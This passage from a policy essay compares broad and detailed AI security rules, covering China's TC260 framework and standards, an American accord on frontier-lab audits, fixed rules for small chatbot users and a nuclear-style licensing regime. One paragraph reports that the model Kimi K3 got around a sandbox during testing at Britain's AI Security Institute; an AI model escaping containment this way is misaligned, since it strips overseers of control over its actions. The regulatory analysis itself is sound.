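This is good evidence that verification matters, but it does not show whether broad requirements or precise ones make companies more secure. Too little public data exists on how secure the companies in each regime are, and Mitch and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about which approach works best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

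### What can safely stay open

The argument that detailed rules date quickly applies mainly to rules about what a company must do. New attacks can make a test obsolete within months, but they rarely change which company is responsible, how soon it must report a problem, who checks or what the penalty is. The better examples of open wording left only the required measures unspecified. Citigroup had no list of forbidden trading strategies, but it knew who regulated it and that the regulator could impose fines. Chemical plants could choose their own locks but had to have a security plan.

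TC260's call for "timely measures" is much vaguer than the pace of technology requires. TC260 could let developers choose the measures but still recommend time limits, such as one hour to suspend an out-of-control system and one day to inform the regulator. Japan's communications ministry left AI agents out of its guideline because the technology was changing too fast, but it could have set a date to return to them.

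China has a way to add detail later. OhmyNews describes a chain from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to how companies grade their own risks. According to SESEC, version 2.0 already had five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", and TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

But detailed requirements can follow a framework years later. China's binding measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard on basic safety requirements for these services, took effect more than two years later, on 1 November 2025.

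China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, and Chinese models already show some of the behaviour it would need to address. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, researchers said in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Regulators can reasonably postpone detail if they set a date for it and adopt temporary rules for the most serious failures. Without a date, companies cannot know how long the vague version will last.

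The most important gap in the American accord is the scope of the audits. Filling it with a long federal rule would be a lot of work for only six companies. The president's AI task force could instead ask each company for its auditor's instructions and object if the instructions left out a major risk, much as officials reviewed the plans of chemical plants. The accord gives the task force no power to compel the companies, but they would find it awkward to refuse. Mitch and colleagues also see the small number of frontier developers as an opportunity to tailor oversight more closely.

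Individual review would not work for the thousands of businesses that use chatbots. Many have no security team, and small health care providers had trouble completing even the risk assessments that HIPAA required. A short list of fixed rules, such as keeping passwords out of the system prompt, is easier for them to follow and much cheaper to check. Fixed rules also work better with companies that would rather not comply, because an inspector can point to the rule instead of negotiating about its purpose.

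The most dangerous systems need clear requirements before anything goes wrong. In nuclear regulation, an operator cannot run a plant without a licence, which the regulator can later suspend or revoke. Mitch and colleagues outline a similar regime for high-risk AI models. Developers would have to register a model and get a security plan approved, and would then face inspections and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the failure. The law could remain fairly general, because each approved plan would set out exactly what the developer must do. Such a regime would need new legislation and enough specialists to judge the plans, and of all the options in the study, it would probably impose the highest costs on developers.
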